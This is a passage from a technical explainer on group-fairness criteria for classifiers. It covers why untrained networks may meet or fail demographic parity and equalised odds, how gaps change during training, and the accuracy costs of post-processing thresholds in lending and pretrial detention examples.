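Every classifier that uses only these features satisfies equalised odds whatever its weights, so an untrained classifier does too. Zhao and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.1. A classifier approves some feature values and refuses the rest, and its true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whose feature values it approves. If good borrowers have the same distribution of features in both groups, this share must also be the same in both. The same reasoning for bad borrowers shows that the false positive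 rates are equal.

Zhao and colleagues state the result for representations, which are features that one part of a network computes from the original ones. The original features are the special case in which that part leaves them unchanged. A network whose early layers produce a suitable representation therefore satisfies equalised odds even if its final layer has random weights.

The proof also covers features that only roughly have this property. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the share of people whose features fall in any one set of values. A classifier's rates of positive predictions for the two groups cannot differ by more than this distance. If the distance between the good borrowers in group 0 and those in group 1 is 5 percentage points, the two true positive rates differ by at most 5 points for any choice of weights.

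Under the same condition, every classifier that uses only these features satisfies equalised odds, so its demographic parity gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. Proposition 3.2 gives this limit in terms of total variation distance, and Theorem 3.1 gives it in terms of the parity gap.

This limit is often far above the actual gap of an untrained classifier. Suppose the bank's features satisfy the condition, and that one draw of random weights gives a TPR of 58% and an FPR of 46% in both groups. The theorem allows a parity gap of up to 30 points, but the actual gap is only 0.3 × 0.12 = 3.6 points. Training on the same features could produce the classifier from the lending example:

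| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in both groups | 58% | 90% |
| FPR in both groups | 46% | 10% |
| Selection rates | 53.2% / 49.6% | 58% / 34% |
| Parity gap | 3.6 points | 24 points |
| Overall error | 43.6% / 44.8% | 10% / 10% |

The untrained classifier satisfies equalised odds and narrowly fails demographic parity, as the original claim predicts. But the trained classifier also satisfies equalised odds, and its demographic parity gap is more than six times as wide. An auditor who used demographic parity alone would prefer the untrained classifier, which is wrong about 44% of applicants. The untrained classifier also narrowly fails overall error parity, which the trained one meets.

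The condition on the features is hard to meet. A browsing history that reveals a person's gender breaks it, because it does so whether or not the person repays. Including group membership as a feature also breaks it. Tang and Zhang note that equalised odds is guaranteed only if the prediction does not use the group directly. An untrained classifier that receives group as an input will almost certainly have a nonzero weight on it, which can make the true and false positive rates differ between groups even if all the other features meet the condition.

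### Features with the same distribution in both groups

Similarly, if the features have the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity, because it selects the same share of each group. Benger and Ligett (2026) state both guarantees for scores in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. If a score satisfies demographic parity or equalised odds, any rule that converts it into decisions preserves that property, including a single threshold for everyone. As explained earlier, calibration does not carry over from scores to decisions in this way.

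Equal feature distributions do not guarantee equal error rates, as another exercise in Zhao's problem set illustrates. The task is to find two variables that are independent but become dependent once the label is known. A student, Dongheng Lin, answered with two fair coin tosses, one for the feature and one for the group, and a label that is positive when they differ. In a lending version of this example, half of each group rents and half owns a home. In group 0, all the renters repay and all the owners default, while in group 1, all the owners repay and all the renters default.

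An untrained classifier that happens to approve renters selects 50% of each group, but it classifies everyone in group 0 correctly and everyone in group 1 incorrectly. Its TPR is 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1, and its FPR is 0% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. It satisfies demographic parity but fails every error-rate criterion by the largest possible margin, even though both base rates are 50%. Real features are unlikely to predict exactly opposite outcomes in the two groups, but the same problem arises whenever a feature predicts repayment better in one group than in the other.

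### Features that differ between groups in other ways

Most data probably fit none of these descriptions, because the features are related to both group and repayment, and neither relationship fully explains the other.

Tang and Zhang work out exactly when a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same features and group can still satisfy equalised odds in this general setting. If it approves some people and refuses others, it must do both in every group. Its approval rate for good borrowers must also be the same in every group, and so must its approval rate for bad borrowers. Equal approval rates usually require the approved set to closely match the distribution of the features, which would happen with random weights only by coincidence.

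They prove a stronger result for linear predictions of an amount, such as how much of a loan someone will repay. In their model, a person's group influences one recorded feature and one unrecorded feature, and both features affect the amount. The recorded feature and the amount each contain random noise. Unless both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, every linear prediction that gives the recorded feature any weight violates equalised odds, whether its weights are trained or random.

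A simple model gives an idea of how wide the gaps might be for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that within each group, each feature independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two groups' averages lie 2 standard deviations apart. The untrained classifier multiplies each feature by a random weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and adds the results. It approves everyone whose total is above the total for the point midway between the two averages.

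Each draw of weights picks out a direction in the space of features, and only the difference between the groups along that direction affects the decisions. If the direction makes an angle θ with the line joining the two averages, the groups' totals are 2 × cos θ standard deviations apart, and

parity gap = 2Φ(|cos θ|) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The widest possible gap is 68 points, when the weights point straight along the line. With many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular line, so most of the difference between the groups has no effect. The median gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features.

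| Number of features | Median parity gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68 points |
| 2 | 52 points |
| 10 | 18 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points |

With 10 features, about 71% of draws have a gap of more than 10 points. With 1,000, fewer than one draw in 10,000 does.

The gap shrinks as features are added because the total distance between the groups is held fixed at 2 standard deviations. If the groups instead differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every feature, each additional feature moves them further apart, which cancels the effect of the extra dimensions. The median gap then stays at about 5 points whether there are 100 features or 100,000. Having many features therefore does not by itself bring an untrained classifier close to demographic parity.

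This model does not yet include repayment. Suppose that half of each group would repay, and that good and bad borrowers also lie 2 standard deviations apart, along a line at right angles to the one separating the groups. In one fairly typical draw with 10 features, the cosine of the angle between the weights and each line is 0.23. The classifier then has these rates:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
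| TPR | 68% | 50% |
| FPR | 50% | 32% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 41% |
| Overall error | 41% | 41% |

The classifier is somewhat informative, since TPR exceeds FPR by 18 points in each group. It fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds by about the same amount, but its overall error rates are equal. Group 0 gets more false positives and group 1 gets more false negatives, and these balance because the two groups are mirror images. The balance depends on the base rates, as in the river example. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the parity gap grows to 23 points and the overall error rates are 39% and 38%.

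The same model also gives a typical parity gap for features that depend on group only through repayment. With 10 features and good and bad borrowers 2 standard deviations apart, the median difference between TPR and FPR is 18 points. The bank's base rates differ by 30 points, so the parity gap is 0.30 × 18 = 5.4 points. This is less than a third of the median gap when the groups themselves are 2 standard deviations apart.

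### One draw of weights and the average over draws

All the gaps so far belong to particular draws of the weights. Averaging over draws can hide them completely.

Suppose each set of weights is exactly as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed. If the classifier approves people whose total is positive, reversing the signs swaps all approvals and refusals. A selection rate of 80% becomes 20%, and the true positive rate, false positive rate and overall error change in the same way. A 60-point gap in favour of group 0 becomes a 60-point gap in favour of group 1. The gaps in each such pair of draws cancel, so the average signed gap is zero for all four measures. Each measure also averages 50% in both groups.

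In the river example, half of the draws have no parity gap, a quarter favour group 0 by 60 points, and a quarter favour group 1 by 60 points. The signed gaps average zero, but their average size is 30 points. In the bell-curve model with 10 features, the average size is 20 points. If a researcher averages the signed gaps of many untrained classifiers, the classifiers will appear to meet every criterion, even if nearly all of them fail.

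If the bank redrew its weights for every applicant, the average over draws would describe its actual decisions. Each person would have a 50% chance of approval regardless of their features, so demographic parity, equalised odds and overall error parity would all hold. Because the bank instead uses one draw for all applicants, a connection between features and group can produce a difference in approval rates.

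Francazi and colleagues find the same contrast in neural networks with two classes. In their theoretical model, the share of the data assigned to each class is exactly half when averaged over draws, whatever the design of the network. For a linear network with inputs centred on zero, a single draw also splits the data about evenly. If the network uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the share varies from draw to draw even with unlimited data and an infinitely wide network. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, increases the imbalance. With both ReLU and max pooling, most draws put nearly all the data in one class. In the extreme limit, each class receives all the data in half of the draws.

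Such a draw is a constant classifier, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds no matter how much the features reveal about group membership. Its overall error rates can still differ widely between groups, as they do for the bank that approves everyone. The criteria an untrained network meets therefore depend on its design as well as on the features. The theory of Francazi and colleagues does not involve protected groups, so measuring how often real networks behave this way requires separate experiments.

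### Which criteria hold in each case

The table applies to a single draw of weights. If the resulting classifier approves everyone or no one, the row for constants applies whatever the features are.

| Classifier or features | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity and equalised odds | Overall error parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each person, or a constant | Holds | Hold | Holds only if base rates are equal or the coin is fair |
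| Features unrelated to the label within each group | Holds only if the draw selects equal shares | Hold exactly when demographic parity does | Holds if both base rates are 50%, otherwise by coincidence |
| Features that depend on group only through the label | Holds only if base rates are equal or TPR = FPR | Hold | Holds only if base rates are equal or FNR = FPR |
| Features with the same distribution in both groups | Holds | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
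| Features that differ between groups in other ways | Holds only by coincidence | Hold only by coincidence | Holds only by coincidence or symmetry |

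## What untrained networks predict and how the gaps change in training

An untrained neural network's design mostly determines whether it puts nearly every applicant in one class or splits them about evenly. Training soon removes most of the imbalance, and after long training, the initial weights have almost no effect on the gaps between groups.

### Why random weights can favour one class

A two-class network has one output per class and predicts the class with the larger output. Francazi and colleagues use "initial guessing bias" to mean an untrained network's tendency to put most of a dataset in one class. To show that a network's design alone can cause this bias, they analysed networks with weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and inputs of pure noise, distributed identically in both classes.

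In a network with one hidden layer between the features and the outputs, each hidden unit computes a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Because the inputs are centred on zero, this sum averages zero over the dataset. ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, so the unit's average becomes positive. Each output is another randomly weighted sum, this time of the hidden units. Its average over the dataset is therefore a randomly weighted sum of positive numbers, which is almost never exactly zero.

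This average acts as an offset, which differs between the two outputs because their weights differ. Suppose the "approve" output averages 3 and the "refuse" output averages 1. The network approves almost everyone if each output varies by about 0.5 from one applicant to the next, but only about 56% if each varies by about 10.

Francazi and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio of variances:

γ = (variance of an output's offset across draws of the weights) / (variance of the output across applicants for one draw)

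A very wide network assigns a share Φ(√γ × z) of the dataset to a given class, where z is a number from a standard bell curve that changes with each draw of the weights. If γ is 0, the share is always half. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Bias Meets Trainability* that if γ is 1, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If γ is above 1, shares near 0% and 100% are the most likely.

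With one hidden layer, γ is easy to work out, because the output weights affect both variances equally and cancel. Applying ReLU to a standard bell curve gives an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so γ is 0.40² / 0.34, or 0.47. Max pooling raises the average. If the network keeps only the largest of four independent ReLU values, the average is 1.05 and the variance 0.45, so γ is about 2.4.

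Tanh, an S-shaped function, treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, so the hidden units still average zero. Average pooling, which replaces several values with their mean, keeps that average at zero. The outputs then have no offsets, and γ is 0. Francazi and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the bias is absent exactly when the hidden units average zero over the data.

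Repeating the ReLU calculation layer by layer gives the figures for deeper networks:

| Network | γ | Median share in the larger class | Draws that put over 90% in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh with average pooling | 0 | 50% | None |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.47 | 68% | 6% |
| ReLU with max pooling over four units, one hidden layer | 2.4 | 85% | 41% |
| ReLU, three hidden layers | 1.5 | 80% | 30% |
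| ReLU, ten hidden layers | 6.8 | 96% | 62% |

Preparing the data badly can create a bias or amplify one, while depth can only amplify a bias that already exists. For example, if a bank enters ages and incomes as positive numbers rather than as differences from the average, the hidden units no longer average zero, even with tanh.

Real images show the same contrast. Francazi and colleagues passed photographs of cats and dogs through many untrained networks with two convolutional layers. Networks with tanh and average pooling most often labelled half of the photographs "dog", while those with ReLU and max pooling most often labelled all or none of them "dog". Real data tend to strengthen the bias, because images resemble one another more than samples of noise do.

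Many modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, found that normalising after ReLU removes the positive averages, so the network splits the data about evenly. Normalising before ReLU lets ReLU create them again. The bias then stays moderate at any depth with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit across many examples, but grows with depth with layer normalisation, which rescales all the units for one example.

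### What a near-constant network means for groups

The theory of initial guessing bias does not include demographic groups, so applying it to fairness between groups is an inference, though the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose an untrained network refuses 2% of the 2,000 applicants in the lending example, or 40 people. Even if all 40 belong to group 1, that group's selection rate is 96% and the other group's is 100%, so the parity gap is at most 4 points. With two groups of equal size, the gap can never exceed twice the share of applicants who receive the less common prediction.

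The limit for equalised odds is looser because each rate covers fewer people. If all 40 refusals fell on the 300 good borrowers in group 1, that group's true positive rate would be 87% and the other group's would be 100%. Both kinds of gap disappear as the network approaches a constant.

A constant network's overall error rates, however, differ between the groups by the full 30-point gap in base rates, like those of the bank that approves everyone. Group 1 has more errors if the network approves everyone, and group 0 has more if it refuses everyone. The randomly drawn weights determine which of these the network does.

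A classifier can assign half of all applicants to each class and still approve the groups at different rates. In the river example, the classifier that approves only northerners approves exactly half of all applicants, yet its parity gap is 60 points. A tanh network without initial guessing bias can therefore have a much wider parity gap than a deep ReLU network that approves 98% of applicants.

A network with every weight set to zero gives the same prediction for every input. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) use this example to prove that a network can start out with individual fairness, which they define as giving the same prediction when only a sensitive feature such as sex changes. But such a network can hardly learn, and they note that small random weights don't guarantee fairness. Making the weights smaller does not help. In a ReLU network without added constants,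 halving every weight shrinks both outputs by the same factor, so the larger output stays larger and every decision stays the same. Zhang and Sun therefore use a separate program to check whether a given set of random weights is fair.

### How quickly the initial bias disappears

If half of the labels are positive and a network puts 98% of cases in one class, its accuracy is at most 52%. Training must therefore remove most of this bias toward one class before the network can predict well.

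An untrained network's preference for one class can disappear quickly in training. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained a 50-layer image network on photographs from ten classes. Before training, the network gave one class an average probability of nearly 100%. During the first pass through the training data, the average probabilities of all ten classes converged to about 10%.

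Later results depended on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With cross-entropy, the standard choice, accuracy rose in every class. With a loss that ignores any example whose correct class has a probability of 10% or less, the network returned to favouring the class it had favoured initially, and classified that class perfectly and the others poorly. This loss is meant to protect training from wrong labels, but here it discarded most of the examples that could have corrected the bias.

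Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether a biased start slows learning. Francazi and colleagues found in 2024 that training took longer to remove a stronger bias. They varied the bias by shifting the inputs while keeping the network the same. Bassi and colleagues instead varied the scale of the random weights. Very deep networks train best at the scale where the correcting signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers, and Bassi and colleagues prove that networks at this scale start out strongly biased. In their experiments with a tanh network and images of clothing, the network learned fastest when it started with the most bias, and it never became very accurate when it started with none. A tanh network can start out biased in their theory because the theory lets each unit add a random constant.

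The two findings are compatible if the bias matters less than whether training can reach every layer. Batch normalisation complicates this, because adjusting the scale of the weights is then no longer enough to reach the best starting point. In Francazi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, moving batch normalisation to after ReLU in a nine-layer image network weakened the initial bias and sped up learning.

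If a bank's network starts out giving nearly every applicant the same prediction, training away that bias would usually also end demographic parity. As the network learns to tell good borrowers from bad ones, its true positive rate rises above its false positive rate, which opens a demographic parity gap when base rates differ between groups.

### How training can favour one group and then the other

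Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, do include groups in their theory. They study a simple linear classifier and two groups of people. Each group's features form a bell-curve cloud with its own centre and variance, and each group has its own rule for who gets a positive label. The labels are +1 and −1, the classifier predicts a number, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. For each group, the average loss is

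loss = 1 − 2αm − 2βk + m² + Δq

Three of these quantities change during training: m is how well the classifier's weights line up with the group's centre, k is how well they line up with its labelling rule, and q is their size. The others are fixed properties of the group: Δ is its variance, α is the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones, and β is a positive constant.

If all the weights are zero, then m, k and q are zero and the loss is exactly 1 in both groups, whatever their sizes, variances and base rates. If the weights are close to zero, the loss is close to 1 in both. This result comes closest to supporting the idea that an untrained model is equally wrong about everyone, but it applies to the loss, not the error rate. A yes-or-no decision depends only on whether the predicted number is positive, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the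 decisions. The loss can therefore be almost exactly 1 in both groups while the classifier misclassifies 30% of one and 60% of the other.

Jain and colleagues define bias as a difference in accuracy between the groups and use the difference in loss to track it. In the general case, training passes through three phases:

| Phase | What the classifier mainly picks up | Group with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
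| Early | Which cloud a person belongs to, as a clue to the label | The larger group with the lower variance |
| Middle | The labelling rules, mostly from people with large feature values | The group with the higher variance |
| Late | A compromise between the two groups' rules | The group whose share of the data times its standard deviation is larger |

In the main example, one group makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the other has a variance of 0.5. The larger group has the lower loss at first, then the smaller group does, and finally the larger group does again. The last switch follows from the rule for the late phase, since the larger group's share times its standard deviation is 0.75 × √0.1, or 0.24, compared with 0.25 × √0.5, or 0.18, for the smaller group. This rule holds when the learning rate is small, so that the weights change only slightly at each step.

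Because the clouds lie far apart, the classifier in this example first lines up with their centres, about 500 times as fast as it lines up with the labelling rules. The parity gap could be very large at this stage. About 67% of the larger group and 56% of the smaller group have positive labels, a difference of 11 points. A classifier that followed only the centres would predict positive for nearly everyone in the larger group and negative for nearly everyone in the smaller one. Its parity gap would be close to 100 points, and its error rates would be about 33% for the larger group and 56% for the smaller.

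Experiments with small neural networks on real images gave similar results. In one, Jain and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. One group made up only 10% of the data but had higher contrast, and the networks did better on it at first and worse later. When the share of rotated digits also differed between the groups, the advantage switched twice. In another experiment, with colour photographs, the relative size of the groups made almost no difference until late in training. An auditor who tests a model partway through training may therefore find that it does better on one group, even though it will do better on the other by the end.

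### Initial weights and the order of the data

If the gaps of an untrained classifier depend on its random weights, different initial weights might also lead to different gaps after training. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested this with small networks that use United States census data to predict whether a person has a high income. They compared men and women by average odds, the mean of the TPR and FPR gaps.

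Training a network involves at least two random choices: its initial weights and the order in which it processes the examples in each epoch. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with both varying, 50 with only the weights varying, and 50 with only the order varying. For the last two sets, they tracked the gaps from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated how closely the gaps in each pair of runs moved together, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 not at all.

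| Measure of the gap | Same data order, different initial weights | Same initial weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Networks with different initial weights went through nearly the same sequence of gaps if they processed the data in the same order. Two networks with identical initial weights had almost unrelated gaps if they processed the data in different orders. The results were similar for predicting employment and for detecting smiles in photographs.

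The order of the training examples matters because the most recent ones strongly affect the gaps. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 trained networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of examples. Within an epoch, their gaps had become similar. Predictions switched between yes and no most often for the smallest subgroup, women with high incomes, at about twice the rate of any other subgroup. Overall accuracy stayed stable, so the total error rate would not have revealed these changes.

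These networks had usually reached a stable accuracy before epoch 100, long before the last measurement. The experiment therefore shows only that training eventually erases the effect of the initial weights, which could still matter earlier in training. It also compared different draws of the initial weights for the same network design, so it does not rule out a lasting effect of the design. In Francazi and colleagues' comparison of normalisation layers, a difference in test accuracy remained after the training curves had come together.

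### Gender bias during the training of a language model

Gaps can also widen late in training. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models with copies saved at many stages of training. They gave the models sentences that mention two people by occupation and use a pronoun, such as "she", that clearly refers to one of them. They then asked the models to label one person's gender as "male", "female" or "not specified".

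For each answer, Patel and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones, then compared the cases where "male" was correct with those where "female" was. This is closer to error-rate parity than to demographic parity, because it compares performance given the correct answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the two scores stayed close until about 80,000 training steps. After that, the model became more accurate and more confident when the answer was "male" than when it was "female".

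Stopping at 80,000 steps would have reduced the difference between the scores from 0.73 to 0.05, which Patel and colleagues describe as a 92.5% increase in fairness. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, would have been 1.7% lower. The formula in their appendix cannot produce a difference above 0.5, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the two values themselves.

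The result depends on one test of stereotypes about two genders, and stopping early might make other biases worse. Patel and colleagues also describe early stopping as a way to work around bias rather than remove it. Still, general performance barely changed while the gap grew, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

### Fair networks inside random ones

A large network with random weights contains a huge number of smaller networks, and some of them may be both accurate and fair. In *Fair Scratch Tickets*, Tang, Yao and colleagues searched for such subnetworks in image models. They chose which random weights to keep, without changing their values, and set the rest to zero.

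The method gives each weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It tests the resulting subnetwork on labelled images, calculates its prediction errors and a penalty for unfairness, and adjusts the scores to reduce both. It then repeats the process with the new scores. On photographs of faces, with gender as the group, subnetworks chosen this way achieved about the same balance between accuracy and demographic parity as ordinary networks trained with the same penalty. They worked best when they kept 10% of the weights.

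The fairness that Tang and colleagues call "inborn" depends on the search for subnetworks as well as on the random weights. Their experiments show that a random network contains fair subnetworks, which doesn't mean the whole network is fair. The search uses the labels and the group of each training example, just as ordinary training with a fairness penalty does. It also chooses from an enormous number of subnetworks, since a layer with only 1,000 weights offers more than 10¹³⁹ ways to keep 100 of them. When Tang and colleagues kept 80% of the weights, which leaves much less room for selection, the subnetworks behaved more like the original random network and their predictions moved towards chance.

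### How small groups distort measured gaps

Even if a classifier treats two groups identically, a test will rarely find a gap of exactly zero. Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 1,000 people from group 0 and 100 from group 1. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the test includes 600 good borrowers from group 0 but only 30 from group 1. If the true TPR is 90% in both groups, the standard error of the measured gap is

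√(0.9 × 0.1 / 600 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.056

The measured gap will therefore fall within about 11 points of zero in 95% of such tests. A bank that finds a TPR of 90% in group 0 and 80% in group 1 cannot tell from this test alone whether its classifier violates equal opportunity. Three more approvals among the 30 good borrowers in group 1 would have closed the gap.

Reporting gaps as absolute values makes this worse, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. In this test, a classifier with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 4.5 points, so an untrained classifier that met equal opportunity perfectly would appear to fail it by a similar margin.

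The parity gap is also uncertain, but less so, because it is calculated from all 100 people in group 1 rather than just the 30 good borrowers. With the bank's true selection rates of 58% and 34%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test would still show clearly that the classifier fails demographic parity. To measure the TPR gap to within 5 points, the bank would need about 180 good borrowers from group 1, which means about 600 applicants from that group instead of 100.

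Ganesh and colleagues used the same test set throughout, so this kind of sampling error does not explain the changes they observed. A small group can therefore make a gap unreliable both because its members' predictions change more between training runs and because each test includes too few of them to measure the gap precisely.

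## How classifiers are made to meet each criterion, and what it costs

A bank whose classifier fails a fairness criterion can change the training data, penalise unfairness during training, or adjust the finished classifier's decisions. Adjusting the decisions needs no retraining, and researchers have worked out the most accurate adjustment for each criterion. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, it is usually a separate threshold for each group. Equalised odds often requires the bank to decide some cases at random as well.

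### Approving more of one group

The bank in the lending example approves 58% of group 0 and 34% of group 1. To approve 58% of both groups, it must accept 240 of the 660 people it refused in group 1. Only 30 of those 660 would repay, so if the bank picks at random, it adds about 11 people who would repay and 229 who would not.

The bank can do better by lowering the group's threshold, which first adds the remaining applicants most likely to repay. The improvement depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width, the same in both groups, and that one shared threshold gives the bank's TPR of 90% and FPR of 10%. The results for 1,000 applicants from group 1 are as follows.

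| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | TPR | FPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 270 | 70 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 240 more, chosen at random | 281 | 299 | 94% | 43% | 32% |
| 240 more, by a lower threshold | 297 | 283 | 99% | 40% | 29% |

With the lower threshold, the bank approves 27 of the 30 good borrowers it had missed, compared with 11 when it chooses at random. Even so, most of the new loans go to people who will default. The last person approved under the lower threshold has about a 3% chance of repaying, compared with 60% for the last person approved in group 0.

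### The most accurate classifier under each criterion

The bank could also reach parity by approving fewer people in group 0, and the most accurate solution combines both approaches. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied how a court decides which defendants to detain before trial. They proved that the best rule is a single risk threshold for everyone when there is no fairness constraint, and a separate threshold for each group under demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

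Under demographic parity, a court must detain the same share of every group, so it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each. This is also the best rule when false positive rates must be equal. If a court detains some low-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones from the same group, it can release the former and detain a larger number of the latter without changing the false positive rate, because fewer high-risk defendants are false positives. The number of detainees who would not have reoffended stays the same, so the net increase consists entirely of people who would have.

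Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, give a formula for the thresholds under demographic parity. If w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and group 0 has the higher selection rate to begin with, the most accurate classifier approves people whose chance of repaying is above

1/2 + t / (2w₀) in group 0, and 1/2 − t / (2w₁) in group 1

where t is just large enough to close the parity gap, or to bring it within a chosen tolerance. With groups of equal size, the two thresholds move equally far in opposite directions. If group 1 made up a tenth of the applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as the other, because changes to a small group's decisions affect fewer people.

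With the bell-curve scores from the lending example, the thresholds have to move a long way. Each cell shows the value for group 0 first, then group 1.

| Classifier | Lowest chance of repaying that it accepts | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, no constraint | 50% / 50% | 61% / 29% | 93% / 83% | 13% / 5% | 10% / 9% |
| Original classifier, with equalised odds | 60% / 30% | 58% / 34% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
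| Most accurate with demographic parity | 90% / 10% | 44% / 44% | 72% / 96% | 2% / 22% | 18% / 17% |

The original classifier applies one score threshold to everyone, but this holds the two groups to different standards of risk. Because more people repay in group 0, the same score means a 60% chance of repayment there and a 30% chance in group 1. Equalised odds lowers this bank's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and demographic parity lowers it by nearly 8. No method could achieve parity with much less error, since the two groups' error rates under parity add up to 34%, and Zhao and Gordon proved that they must add up to at least 30%.

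### Finding a shared point for equalised odds

Equalised odds reduces accuracy little in that example because the scores separate good from bad borrowers equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that people in group 1 have shorter credit histories, and that the classifier has a TPR of only 70% and an FPR of 20% for them, compared with 90% and 10% for group 0.

Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by plotting FPR against TPR for each group. For each group, the bank can follow its classifier, do the opposite, approve everyone, or refuse everyone. These four policies are the corners of a four-sided region. The bank can reach any point in the region by choosing among the policies at random, but it cannot reach a point outside without new information. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. The bank can find the point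 with the lowest expected cost by solving a linear program with four unknowns: the probability of approving a person in each group after a "yes" from the classifier, and after a "no".

In this case, group 1's region lies entirely inside group 0's, and the most accurate shared point is group 1's existing TPR of 70% and FPR of 20%. The bank therefore keeps its decisions for group 1 unchanged and makes its decisions for group 0 less accurate. In group 0, it approves a random 76% of the people its classifier would accept and a random 14% of those it would refuse. Group 0's overall error rate rises from 10% to 26%, while group 1's stays at 23%.

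A score gives the bank more choice than a yes-or-no prediction. As the threshold moves, each group's FPR and TPR trace out a curve, called the ROC curve, and the bank can reach any point between this curve and the diagonal, where FPR equals TPR. If the two groups' curves cross at a useful point, one threshold per group is enough. Otherwise, at least one group needs two thresholds. The bank approves everyone in that group above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. At each FPR, the highest TPR that both groups can reach is the one on the lower curve, which belongs to the group that is harder to predict.

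Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match. If the scores take many different values, the bank can always achieve this by setting one threshold per group, without flipping a coin.

### Costs in lending and pretrial detention

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each criterion using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared each policy with the most profitable one, which has no fairness constraint and sets a separate threshold for each race.

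| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, and equalised odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy. With a single threshold, Black borrowers who would not default are much less likely to qualify than white borrowers who would not default. Under demographic parity, they are more likely to qualify. The profit figures are an illustration rather than a forecast for a real lender. They count a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this measure partly because it makes the criteria easier to tell apart.

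Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that the losses from meeting each criterion ranked in the same order in a very different setting. They used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a defendant as positive if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. Under each rule, the court had to detain 30% of defendants. With one threshold for everyone, it would detain 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 31% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white.

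Demographic parity removes the difference in detention rates between groups, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that released defendants would then commit 9% more violent crime than under a single threshold. About 17% of those detained would be people whom the single threshold would have released. For equal false positive rates, the corresponding estimates are 7% and 14%. All of these estimates treat arrests as a record of who committed crimes, so they could be wrong if that record is inaccurate.

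### Why fair classifiers toss coins

Random decisions can also help with demographic parity when many people share the same score. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example that can be restated in terms of lending. Everyone in group 0 has a bank account, and 75% of them would repay. Half of group 1 has an account, and half of those people would repay. The rest of group 1 has no account, and none of them would repay.

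A bank that always gives the same answer to people with the same features and group must approve all of group 0 or none of it. Demographic parity then requires it to make the same decision for everyone in group 1, and if the groups are equally large, it is right 50% of the time. If it instead approves a random half of group 0 and everyone in group 1 who has an account, it still satisfies parity and is right 62.5% of the time. The problem disappears with finer scores. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier randomizes only for people exactly at the threshold, so it needs very little randomness when almost no one is there.

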